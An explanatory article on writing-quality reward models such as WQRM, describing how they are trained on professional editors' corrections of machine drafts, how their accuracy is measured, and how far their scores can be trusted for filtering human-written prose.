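# Writing-quality reward models as filters for human prose, and what they can say about "AI slop"

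## What a writing-quality score is and what it is used for

A writing-quality reward model is a program that takes a passage of prose and returns a judgement, usually a number, of how well written it is. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) released one family of these models, the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), which score a paragraph from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two. Complaints about "AI slop" made this work more urgent. Chakrabarty and colleagues liken this low-effort machine text to spam in old inboxes, though people still dispute what the term covers.

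### How a model learns from a verdict

The name "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. For many goals, nobody can write the reward as a formula, but people can say which of two attempts is better. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) traces the idea from robotics, where researchers inferred rewards from such comparisons, to machine-written summaries and then to chatbots. Today the term usually means a model that has learned from people's preferences to output a number proportional to some aspect of a text's quality, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) defines it.

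Take two invented openings to the same paragraph.

> A. The rain beat on the roof like a thousand tiny drums, echoing the storm inside her.
>
> B. Rain beat on the roof. She had checked the phone at every red light since Dover.

An editor prefers B. A model early in its training gives A a score of 5.0 and B a score of 4.5, so it has the pair the wrong way round. To turn two scores into a prediction, the standard recipe uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

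P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are 5.0 and 4.5, the formula gives B a 38% chance of winning. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the editor's choice. The editor chose B, so the penalty is 0.97. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty, then moves on to another pair. If, after many pairs, the scores are 4.0 for A and 5.5 for B, the prediction for B rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20. If training has gone well, the model will also give sensible scores to paragraphs that no editor has judged. *RLMR* (2025) describes a writing reward model trained this way on 200,000 samples, each a prompt with two responses and a person's choice between them.

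The formula uses only the difference between two texts' scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. A model trained only on judgments of which text is better can therefore rank texts, but no fixed point on its scale means "good". The versions of WQRM that score texts from 1 to 10 avoid this problem because they are trained to predict the scores directly.

The verdict also leaves out the editor's reasons. The editor may have disliked the simile in A, or the storm inside her, or may just have liked the red lights. Oprea and Bâra point out that a preference combines several criteria into one signal, and that a model may learn from it to favor superficial features, such as length or politeness.

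### Scalar and pairwise scoring

A scalar scorer gives a single text a number, while a pairwise scorer picks the better of two texts. A scalar scorer can always be used to compare two texts by scoring both and seeing which number is larger. Using a pairwise scorer to rate many texts is laborious. Comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 paragraphs means running the scorer 499,500 times, and a shortcut such as a tournament still only ranks the paragraphs within that set.

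A pairwise scorer's verdict can depend on which text comes first. To correct for this, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran each comparison in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The verdict alone also doesn't show how much the texts differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 pairwise trials and 50 single-text trials per question, on 29 tasks, with two OpenAI models as judges. The models often picked a winner even when the average scores they gave the two texts barely differed.

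Some reward models write a critique before giving a verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these generative reward models and contrasts them with scalar reward models, which assign a number directly.

### Accuracy, correlation and kappa

Researchers commonly use three measures to compare a scorer with human readers. One is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the scorer picks the text that people picked. A scorer that matches them on 74 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 74%, while random guessing would get about 50%. Chance accuracy falls as the number of candidates rises, and Malik and colleagues put four texts in each comparison partly to lower it to 25%. On 100 pairs, random guessing will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 56% on a test that small is very weak evidence that the scorer does better than chance.

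Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (in step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly opposed). If readers rank four stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and a scorer ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.8. A scorer that scores every text three points too high can still correlate perfectly with readers' scores. This error doesn't affect the ranking, but it is a serious problem if someone wants to keep every text that scores above 7.

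Kappa corrects agreement for luck. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have remained:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. Kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance. If chance means tossing a fair coin, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. Cohen's kappa, a common version, instead estimates chance from how often each judge uses each label, which can change the result a great deal. Two editors who each call 90% of paragraphs "good" would agree on 82% of them by chance, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

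### Four tools that answer different questions

Researchers apply at least four kinds of program to the same paragraph, and the programs' outputs are easy to confuse.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-quality reward model | Is it well written? | Readers' or editors' judgements of prose |
| General reward model | Is it a good answer? | Preferences between chatbot replies |
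| LLM judge | What does a prompted model prefer? | A general language model and a set of instructions |
| AI-text detector | Did a machine write it? | Known samples of human and machine text |

Malik and colleagues' test set gives an idea of what counts as a good answer for a general reward model. Its 1,865 prompts cover six categories: factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally correct answers. None of these covers prose style, so a reply can do well on all six and still be dull to read.

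An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the sort of program behind a chatbot, used to rate or compare texts without being trained specially for the job. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists the usual forms as pairwise comparison, scalar scoring and critique guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). These judges are cheap and quick to set up, but they have systematic biases, which Zheng and colleagues documented in 2023 and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) summarises. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which an LLM compared a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, with a machine-written version of the same scene. The LLM chose the machine's version and praised it as "tighter and more focused".

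An AI-text detector is meant to classify text as human or machine-written, regardless of its quality. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the detector Pangram cuts a text into windows and labels each one, and a book's score is the percentage of windows not labelled as human. That study cites a false-positive rate of 0.04% (human text wrongly flagged) and a false-negative rate of 0.14% (machine text missed). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a later version flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from the control period, but caught only about 71% of the machine text in languages other than English.

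The tools can give very different results on the same texts. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) gave 100 story prompts to several language models and ran three of the four kinds of tool on the results. On a scale of 1 to 7, their LLM judge gave the ordinary stories from GPT-5 4.20 and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.18. A measure based on a creative-writing reward model reversed the order, with 1.03 for GPT-5 and 6.41 for Gemini. The detector classed none of the stories from either model as human. The reward-based measure also rises with variety among a model's answers, but the two models were about equally varied, so most of the gap probably comes from the reward model.

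### Why writing is harder to score than mathematics or code

A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against a set of tests, so training on such tasks can use a rule that returns "correct" or "incorrect". *StoryAlign* (2026) contrasts this with writing, which is subjective and has no standard solution. People have to judge the writing instead, and Chakrabarty and colleagues add that useful judgments of prose take expertise, which makes them expensive to collect.

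A judge choosing between two texts will be right half the time just by guessing. Li and colleagues argue that training on verdicts alone can therefore reinforce bad critiques that happened to end in the right choice. This is less of a problem with hard mathematical questions, which have so many possible answers that a wrong method rarely produces the right one.

Readers also differ in their judgements. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a team at ByteDance trained 11 annotators for eight hours and had them rate machine-written pieces on a four-point scale. Even so, the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the ratings differed by at least a point. It also removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, and pairs of very unequal length. That left 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese where the choice depended almost entirely on taste. On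 average, four general scalar reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time and 14 LLM judges did so 53.9% of the time, both close to chance. Reward models of this type reach about 95% on tests with objective answers, so much of their apparent judgement seems to come from spotting mistakes.

Taste may still be learnable despite that result. One generative reward model in the same study reached 81.8% on the English pairs, although two others in the series reached only 50% to 63%. Training on the right material also helps. In *LitBench* (2025), which uses Reddit votes on stories as its human preferences, trained reward models beat prompted LLM judges, and the best agreed with the human preference 78% of the time. That model was scalar and did slightly better than its generative counterpart, so the two studies differ on which design is better. They also draw on different people, and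 Reddit voters may well value different things in a story than trained annotators do.

### Three uses of a score

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) groups the uses of reward models by when the score is used: choosing data, training a model, or picking among a finished model's outputs. For prose, these uses are filtering existing text, providing a training signal, and ranking new text.

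Filtering means scoring a collection of texts and keeping those that score above a cut-off. It is useful for collections too large for people to grade. The book collection from which Pham and colleagues drew human-written paragraphs has 197,000 titles and more than 160 million paragraphs, and a panel of editors could grade only a tiny fraction of it. A filter needs a single number for each text, and that number must mean the same thing for a paragraph of memoir as for a paragraph of science fiction.

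Ranking is less demanding because the scores need only be in the right order within one small group of texts on the same subject. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this with 20 edited versions of each draft.

The score can be used to train the writing model. The model produces text, the reward model scores or compares it, and training makes the preferred kind of text more likely. The reward model most needs to be reliable in this use, because the writing keeps changing in response to the scores and may drift toward whatever the reward model overrates.

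High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well a scorer will work for training a writing model. Raychev and colleagues trained some judges of stories to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size tested. But when the judges were used to train writing models, those that answered at once produced the higher-rated writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with those votes on 79% of unseen pairs, so human readers might have ranked the writers differently. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the cause is uncertain. Malik and colleagues found that results with general reward models could also fall sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families, however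 well the reward model had done on the benchmark.

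## How a scorer is trained on editors' corrections

WQRM was trained to judge prose on pairs of texts, each made up of a machine draft and its corrected version. Asking people which of two texts is better is the simplest way to collect preferences, but Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that two machine drafts may share the same faults, so choosing between them does little to show a model how to avoid those faults. They asked professional writers to correct the drafts instead. The two versions usually describe the same events in many of the same words, so any improvement must come from the corrections.

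### The drafts and their editors

The collection of pairs is called LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". To get realistic writing tasks, the researchers selected paragraphs of published prose that could stand alone, had GPT-4o turn each one into an open-ended question, and threw out questions that were badly formed or too specific. That left 1,057 questions, such as what a woman named Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. Of the source paragraphs, 815 came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, 212 from travel, food and personal writing in *The New York Times*, and 30 from the advice column *Dear Sugar*.

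Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) then each answered about a third of the questions, with answers averaging 205 words. Their prompt included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and to focus on nuance, simplicity and subtext. The editors therefore marked faults that remained despite these instructions. The pairs do not include the published paragraphs, so LAMP contains no prose that a person wrote from scratch.

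The list of faults came from eight writers with training at the level of a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). In a first round, they edited 25 drafts each and described every problem in their own words, which gave about 50 different labels. Two of the researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping a category only if it drew on labels from at least four of the eight writers. In the main round, 18 MFA-trained writers edited all 1,057 drafts in batches of 25, earning $100 for each batch, which took about three hours. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and assigned each to one of the seven categories or, in ten cases, to "other".

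Awkward word choice and phrasing made up 28% of the edits. In one draft the sky "seemed to hover", which the editor changed to "hovered". Poor sentence structure, such as run-on sentences, made up 20%. Unnecessary exposition, which means repeating a point or explaining what the reader can already infer, made up 18%, and clichés made up 17%. The remaining 17% covered purple prose (overly ornate writing), lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses.

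The WQRM paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues reprints a draft in which the narrator sits in a parked car in torrential rain, waiting for a phone call. The editor cut the comparison of the drumming rain to the narrator's heartbeat, leaving only the rain getting heavier, and broke up a run-on sentence about skidding cars and people running for cover. After these and other edits, the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

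Most edits were similarly modest. Replacements made up 74%, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. Excluding deletions, about 70% of the edits kept the original meaning according to an automatic measure of similarity, although the researchers concede that their cut-off was fairly arbitrary. Some editors did invent new material, which is a different skill from trimming a simile. One draft contained a vague phrase about a break from the unsaid words floating between the characters. The editor changed this to time to think of what to say, and added that the woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black.

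### Where the scores come from

Each writer scored every paragraph twice on a scale from 1 to 10, once for the draft and once for the edited version. The writers used the scale very differently. One gave the drafts a median score of 7, another a median of 2. To correct for this, the researchers converted each score into a distance from that writer's own average:

z = (score − writer's mean) / writer's standard deviation

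They then rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10. Suppose a generous writer, whose scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, gives a paragraph 8. A strict writer, whose scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, gives another paragraph 5. Each score is one standard deviation above that writer's average, so both paragraphs end up with the same rescaled score.

This removes differences in strictness, but it also makes every score relative to the other paragraphs the same writer read. Ten of the 18 writers edited 25 paragraphs or fewer, so their averages are rough. After the correction, the drafts averaged 4.5 for fiction and between 5.0 and 5.2 for non-fiction, so the scale's midpoint of 5 is roughly the level of a typical machine draft from 2024. These averages don't show where the average human paragraph would fall.

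A second weakness is that the writers graded their own corrections. The researchers hoped the two scores would help writers notice their own improvement and motivate them to keep improving. Probably few writers rated an edited version below the draft.

The 2024 paper includes a test of the assumption that an edited paragraph is better than its draft. Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of a paragraph: the draft, a version edited by one of their colleagues, and a version edited by a language model. They didn't know which was which, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. Across 600 rankings, the human-edited version came first 65% of the time and the draft came last 60% of the time. The assumption therefore holds up well on average, but it will still be wrong for some pairs, where another writer would have preferred the draft. The judges also came from the same small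 group as the editors.

Editors also disagreed about what needed correcting. When three of them worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Chakrabarty and colleagues scored the overlap between the marked passages at 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score fell to 0.23 when they counted only overlaps where the editors named the same fault. Two editors marked the same simile about numbers glaring like an unsolvable riddle, but one called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition, and both descriptions seem fair.

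### Four training examples from one edited paragraph

The version of LAMP used for WQRM is larger than the one in the 2024 paper. It has 1,282 pairs, with paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. The researchers used 1,000 pairs for training, 67 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 215 for testing.

One pair can yield up to four training examples. For the paragraph about the rain, they would be:

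| What the model reads | Correct answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, then edited version | The second is better | Pairwise (P) |
| Edited version, then draft | The first is better | Pairwise (P) |
| Draft alone | 3.3 | Scalar (R) |
| Edited version alone | 7.0 | Scalar (R) |

The pairwise version of WQRM, P, trains on the first two rows, and the scalar version, R, trains on the last two. A combined version, PR, trains on all four. A set of 1,000 pairs therefore gives 2,000 examples each for P and R, and 4,000 for PR.

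The training examples should include both orders, because if the edited version always came second, a model could get every example right by answering "the second" regardless of the text.

A pairwise example omits the size of the improvement, so a paragraph that went from 3.3 to 7.0 counts the same as one that went from 6.0 to 6.5. A scalar example keeps the size, but also the noise in the writers' scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the two can complement each other, since the model trained on both had the highest overall accuracy on their benchmark. They mostly mean this model when they write "WQRM" without qualification.

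Neither kind uses the most detailed part of LAMP, which is the exact phrases the editors marked and the problem they named in each. The training examples contain only whole paragraphs and a verdict or score, so the model has to infer which of the eight or so changes mattered. This signal is much weaker than the editors' annotations, but it has the advantage of not requiring the model to reproduce category names that the editors rarely agreed on.

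It is also unclear whether the scorer was trained on drafts by Llama. The WQRM paper suggests that the scorer works better on text from GPT-4o than on text from Llama partly because the training data included no Llama paragraphs. But the 2024 paper lists 296 Llama drafts among the original 1,057. If the larger collection includes all 296, some must have been used in training, because only 282 pairs were kept out of it.

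### How the small model turns a paragraph into a number

The researchers built the best-performing versions of WQRM on ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, which is a type of language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. An encoder splits a paragraph into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. It processes the whole paragraph at once, so the vector for a word reflects the words on both sides of it. For example, "heavy" gets a different vector in "heavy rain" than in "heavy blanket".

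To get a score, the scalar version pools the vectors of all the tokens into a single vector h for the paragraph, for instance by averaging them. It then multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The result can be any number, positive or negative, so a last step squeezes it into the range of the editors' scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this step as a scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve stretched to fit between 1 and 10. The simplest formula that matches their description is

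score = 1 + 9 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here is an invented example with a vector of only three numbers. Real ones are far longer. Let h be (0.8, −0.5, 0.2), the weights (1.0, 0.6, −0.5) and b 0.1. Then

z = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50

and the score is 1 + 9 × 0.622 = 6.6. If this was the edited paragraph about the rain, the target was 7.0. The penalty during training is the square of the error, here 0.4² = 0.16. Had the model given the paragraph a score of 3.3, the penalty would have been 13.7. Squaring makes one large mistake much more costly than several small ones. Training changes the weights of the whole encoder as well as those in the last step, so the vectors themselves shift to reflect whatever distinguishes edited paragraphs from drafts.

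Because the curve is S-shaped, the same increase in z adds less to the score near the top of the scale. Raising z from 0 to 1 lifts the score by about 2.1 points, from 5.5 to 7.6, but raising it from 3 to 4 lifts it by only about 0.3, from 9.6 to 9.8. The score approaches 10, but no paragraph can reach it exactly.

The pairwise version handles comparison in an unusual way. It doesn't score the two paragraphs and feed the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula. It reads both paragraphs together, with a marker between them, and produces one vector for each, u and v. It then computes their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same):

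c = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The scorer can indicate which paragraph is better because the encoder processes both together and can produce different vectors when they swap places. Cosine similarity alone can't do this, since it is the same whichever vector comes first. Training has to make the two vectors point the same way when, say, the second paragraph is better, and different ways when the first is.

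The penalty, cross-entropy, is the same negative logarithm as in the Bradley–Terry recipe. It requires a probability between 0 and 1, and the researchers don't explain how they convert c into one. One simple choice would be (1 + c) / 2. If c is 0.4, the probability that the second paragraph is better would be 0.7. The penalty would be 0.36 if the second paragraph was the edited one, and 1.20 if the first was.

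Filtering therefore takes the scalar or the combined version, which is one reason why the editors' scores matter so much, for all their flaws.

### A large model with machine-written reasons

Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained seven versions based on Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that generates text. The model receives one or two paragraphs with instructions and has to reply in a fixed format with either the number of the better paragraph or a score. The researchers trained these versions with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. This uses less memory than adjusting all of the model's weights.

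Having the model write out its score changes what it learns from its mistakes. The sample prompt asks for a whole number, so a target of 3.3 presumably becomes 3. The penalty is again cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability given to the correct text. If the right answer is 7, a model that leans toward 6 gets the same penalty as one that leans toward 1, provided both gave 7 the same probability. Squared error would give the model leaning toward 6 a much smaller penalty. This may help explain why the plain scalar version of Llama did slightly worse than chance on the benchmark. The researchers were surprised that ModernBERT did better than a much larger model, and suggest that the cause could be the less resource-intensive training method or the way the penalty works.

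A model that generates text can explain its judgments, but LAMP had no written explanations to learn from. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write explanations for the LAMP paragraphs, guided by five examples from two professional writers. Each example either compared two paragraphs or criticised one, with quotations from the text. The researchers call the generated explanations "silver" rationales, as opposed to the gold standard of human ones.

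In one example, Claude prefers a paragraph in which a mother slowly emerges from her grief to a version that compares her recovery to a delicate bloom after a harsh winter, calling the first more concise and direct. In another, it faults a parent's account of saying goodbye to a child for spelling out the guilt instead of revealing it through action. These reasons are plausible and close to the editors' own categories, but they are Claude's guesses about other people's judgments, and Claude had also written about a third of the original drafts.

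Four of the seven Llama versions used the rationales. Two had to write a rationale along with the verdict. The other two received the rationale as part of the input during training but not during testing. The researchers treat this input as a training aid, and cite earlier work in which explanations made models less likely to rely on misleading surface cues. Supplying the rationale during training worked slightly better than making the model write one, and both methods did better than using no rationales.

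### Human paragraphs with assigned scores

A scorer trained on LAMP learns only from machine drafts and edited versions of those drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that such a model doesn't fully learn to reward better human writing. To compare language models with accomplished authors, they therefore added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data and retrained the model.

Five award-winning authors wrote 100 of these paragraphs, 20 each, and every one received a score of 10.0. The other 80 were by MFA students who had published in literary magazines such as *Electric Lit*, *Joyland* and *The Paris Review*, and each received 7.5. The researchers reason that publication in such a magazine involves scrutiny, so the students' paragraphs should be of decent quality. In a footnote, they call the 7.5 a design decision, chosen as the midpoint between 5 (average) and 10 (the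 best).

An editor's score, however rough, is a reaction to a particular paragraph, whereas the 10.0 and the 7.5 depend on who wrote the paragraph and where it appeared. Award-winning authors write some flat paragraphs, and a student's best paragraph may be better than an author's worst, but the labels can't reflect this. There is also no evidence that 7.5 separates good prose from mediocre prose, so anyone who uses it as a filter's cut-off is relying on a midpoint that the researchers picked for convenience.

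The additions are few, but they make up about one in twelve of the scored paragraphs. Their target score is 10.0, which the S-shaped curve approaches but never reaches, so training keeps pushing the award winners' scores up however high they already are.

It's worth working out what squared error does with labels like these. Suppose the model learns to recognise published literary prose, but can't tell the award winners from the students. The penalty is then smallest if it gives all 180 paragraphs their average label:

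(100 × 10.0 + 80 × 7.5) / 180 = 8.9

In the researchers' own comparison, which used other paragraphs, the retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and MFA students 8.6. The similar scores add to the suspicion that the model rewards human authorship, though the students may have written nearly as well, since they were imitating those authors.

No human-written paragraph in the training data has a low score. Adding some weak human paragraphs, perhaps from rejected submissions or abandoned manuscripts, would have made the model rely on something other than signs of a human author. Editors could have scored them in the same way as the drafts.

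### What the model can learn about good writing

Chakrabarty and colleagues briefly describe good writing standards as "fewer clichés, avoiding revealed subtext, and minimal use of ornamental/purple prose". Revealed subtext means stating outright what a scene already implies. All three standards are about leaving things out. The 2024 paper also holds that overwriting is a bigger problem than underwriting. It cites George Orwell's rule against using a long word where a short one will do, and John McPhee's description of his craft as "writing by omission".

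Many editors would share this view of prose, but it's narrow. One of the editors' categories, lack of specific detail, covers writing that needs more, but only 8% of the edits were insertions, and deletions were more than twice as common. Many edited paragraphs are therefore probably shorter than their drafts, and a scorer could learn a general preference for brevity from that alone.

The scores emphasise surface faults more than the edits do. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that drafts that scored 2 received 10.2 edits on average, while drafts that scored 10 received 2.4. Edits for clichés and awkward phrasing became rarer as scores rose, but edits for unnecessary exposition and lack of detail stayed about as common. The writers apparently lowered their scores more readily for clichés than for vagueness. A scalar model trained on those scores therefore gets less training signal to penalise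 a paragraph that is cleanly written but has little content.

The scorer could also easily underrate writers who are ornate on purpose. In LAMP, elaborate language comes overwhelmingly from machines, and editors mostly cut it. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that elaborate prose can be original and becomes a cliché only through overuse, but the training pairs contain few examples that could teach a model the difference. Some of the award winners' paragraphs may help, but there are only 20 from each of five authors.

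Other aspects of quality hardly vary within a pair. The edited version normally keeps the draft's premise, characters and order of events, so the pairs teach the model little about telling a good idea from a poor one. Paragraphs of a few hundred words can't show whether a story holds together over thirty pages, a limitation the 2024 paper mentions. Factual accuracy played no part in the editing, since most of the drafts were fiction. The paper also warns that its findings may not apply to journalism, technical writing or science.

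Language models rarely misspell words or make basic grammatical mistakes, so LAMP's editors had few such errors to correct, apart from shifts of tense. The model might have learned from its earlier training that "recieve" is unusual, but LAMP gives it hardly any evidence that editors would mind. LAMP also gives it hardly any evidence about rambling anecdotes, or paragraphs that mention someone without saying who they are. Anyone who used the score to sort a large collection of human writing would meet these problems all the time.

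The model's training data contained many examples of habits shared by three particular language models. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine drafts, and phrases such as "sense of", "weight of" and "mix of" were common there but rare or absent in the published paragraphs on which the questions were based. The editors changed about half of the phrases built like "a pang of nostalgia and". A scorer could therefore do well on LAMP partly by learning to recognise stock phrases from 2024. Those phrases were faults in the drafts, but their absence from a human paragraph is weak evidence that the paragraph is good.

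## How well the scores match expert judges

WQRM was trained on machine drafts and their corrections, so whether its scores match readers' judgments of other kinds of text has to be tested. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five existing collections of paired texts, which they assembled into the Writing Quality Benchmark (WQ). They also had nine professional writers rank paragraphs that WQRM had scored. WQRM did clearly better than chance in both tests. However, only a small part of the benchmark compares two human-written texts, and the trial with writers included no such comparisons, so the evidence is weakest for filtering human prose.

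### What the benchmark contains

Each item in the benchmark has a writing instruction, two responses, and a label for the better one. The benchmark's five parts differ in who wrote the responses and whether anyone judged them.

| Part | What each pair compares | Words per text | Comparisons | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 200–400 | 1,120 | Assumed |
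| Art or Artifice | Human and AI stories, or two AI stories | 1,500–3,000 | 144 | Experts |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and edited versions of them | 200–400 | 1,206 | Experts |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 200–400 | 300 | Assumed |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts | 200–2,500 | 1,959 | Crowd votes |

Synthetic Mirror uses 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* flash fiction by writers such as Alice Munro and Jhumpa Lahiri. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a new version of every paragraph from a summary of its content and a note on its author and voice. The benchmark labels the original as better in all 560 pairs, although nobody compared the two versions in each pair.

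Style Mimic also assumes its labels, counting an award-winning author's paragraph as better than a student's recreation of it. Its 28 MFA students studied 20 samples of an author's work, then recreated a paragraph by that author from an instruction. In one pair, Cheryl Strayed describes her mother's last full day in hospital, and a student describes the same day. Both paragraphs mention the green Jell-O and the very blue eyes.

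Experts judged the texts in two of the parts, Art or Artifice and LAMP-test. For each of 12 prompts in Art or Artifice, three experts ranked a published story against versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. LAMP-test appears to reuse the 2024 paper's blind rankings of drafts and their machine-edited and human-edited versions.

LM Arena is a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same request and vote for one. The researchers took the English creative-writing requests from a release of these votes and used GPT-4o to discard those that weren't really creative writing.

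The benchmark's 4,729 pairs include only 3,344 distinct ones, because every part except LM Arena includes each pair twice, once in each order. The repetition is a useful check on a pairwise scorer, but a scalar scorer's result is the same in either order. Experts judged 675 of the distinct pairs, crowd voters judged 1,959, and the other 710 have assumed labels.

### Accuracy on the five parts

The next table shows how often each program chose the text labelled as better. WQRM-PR is the combined version of the scorer, and WQRM-R is the purely scalar one. Skywork is a general reward model, and Pangram is an AI-text detector. The other two, o3 and GPT-4o, are OpenAI models prompted to act as judges, and only o3 reasons before it answers. All six date from spring 2025 or earlier.

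| Model | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM-PR | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| WQRM-R | 100.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| Pangram | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

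The headline accuracy of 74.3% is the plain mean of the five parts:

(99.8 + 80.6 + 72.6 + 67.3 + 51.0) / 5 = 74.3

The 144 comparisons in Art or Artifice therefore count as much as the 1,959 in LM Arena. Weighting the parts by their number of comparisons lowers the figure to 70.0%. Counting each distinct pair once lowers it to 64.4%, because LM Arena then makes up more than half of the benchmark. All three figures are correct averages for different mixtures of text. Anyone using the scorer will learn more from its result on the part that most resembles their own texts.

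Synthetic Mirror raises WQRM-PR's mean the most. Without it, the mean would be 67.9%. Eight of the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested had near-perfect scores on Synthetic Mirror, including Pangram, which does not judge quality. GPT-4o scored 7.5%, far below chance, because it chose the machine-written paragraph more than nine times out of ten. GPT-4o had written half of those paragraphs itself.

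WQRM has its clearest advantage on LAMP-test. Both OpenAI models did worse than chance there, so they tended to prefer the versions that the writers had ranked lower. WQRM-R agreed with the writers on 76.1% of the pairs, with a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. This is good evidence that the scorer learned what the editors' corrections had in common, but LAMP-test is also the part of the benchmark most like the training data, with the same kinds of drafts and corrections.

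The result on Art or Artifice is more surprising, because its stories are several times longer than the paragraphs WQRM was trained on. But the test has only 72 distinct pairs, so the 80.6% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and o3's lead over WQRM amounts to three or four pairs.

Some of WQRM's success on this part may also come from recognising the human story. The paper gives the share of human–machine pairs as a quarter, but one human story and three machine stories make six pairs, half of which include the human story. A share of half also fits Pangram's result better, since a detector that was perfect on half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%, close to Pangram's 72.6%. If WQRM got all 36 human–machine pairs right, as it nearly did on Synthetic Mirror, it got only 22 of the 36 machine–machine pairs right, or 61%.

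Perhaps the fairest summary uses only the 675 pairs that experts compared. WQRM-PR matched the experts' preference in about 73% of them and WQRM-R in about 77%. These figures are close to the headline accuracy, but for a different reason, since nearly nine in ten of these pairs compare versions of a machine draft.

### Two human paragraphs

Style Mimic is the only part that comes close to the task of a filter for human prose. WQRM-R got 59.3% of it right, or 89 of the 150 distinct pairs. The standard error is

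√(0.593 × 0.407 / 150) = 0.040

so the 95% margin is about 8 points, and the true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 67%. The lower end is barely better than tossing a coin. Using all 300 comparisons in the formula would shrink the margin to less than 6 points, but that would be a mistake, since half of them are repeats.

The real uncertainty is probably larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention elsewhere that Style Mimic has 50 writing instructions, so each original paragraph seems to appear in about three pairs. If the scorer scores an original too low, it may well get all three pairs wrong.

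WQRM-PR did better, with 67.3%, or 12 more pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether WQRM-PR scored the paragraphs separately or compared them side by side. The purely pairwise version got 67.0%, so the improvement may come from comparing the paragraphs directly, which a filter can't do. For filtering, 59.3% is the safer figure.

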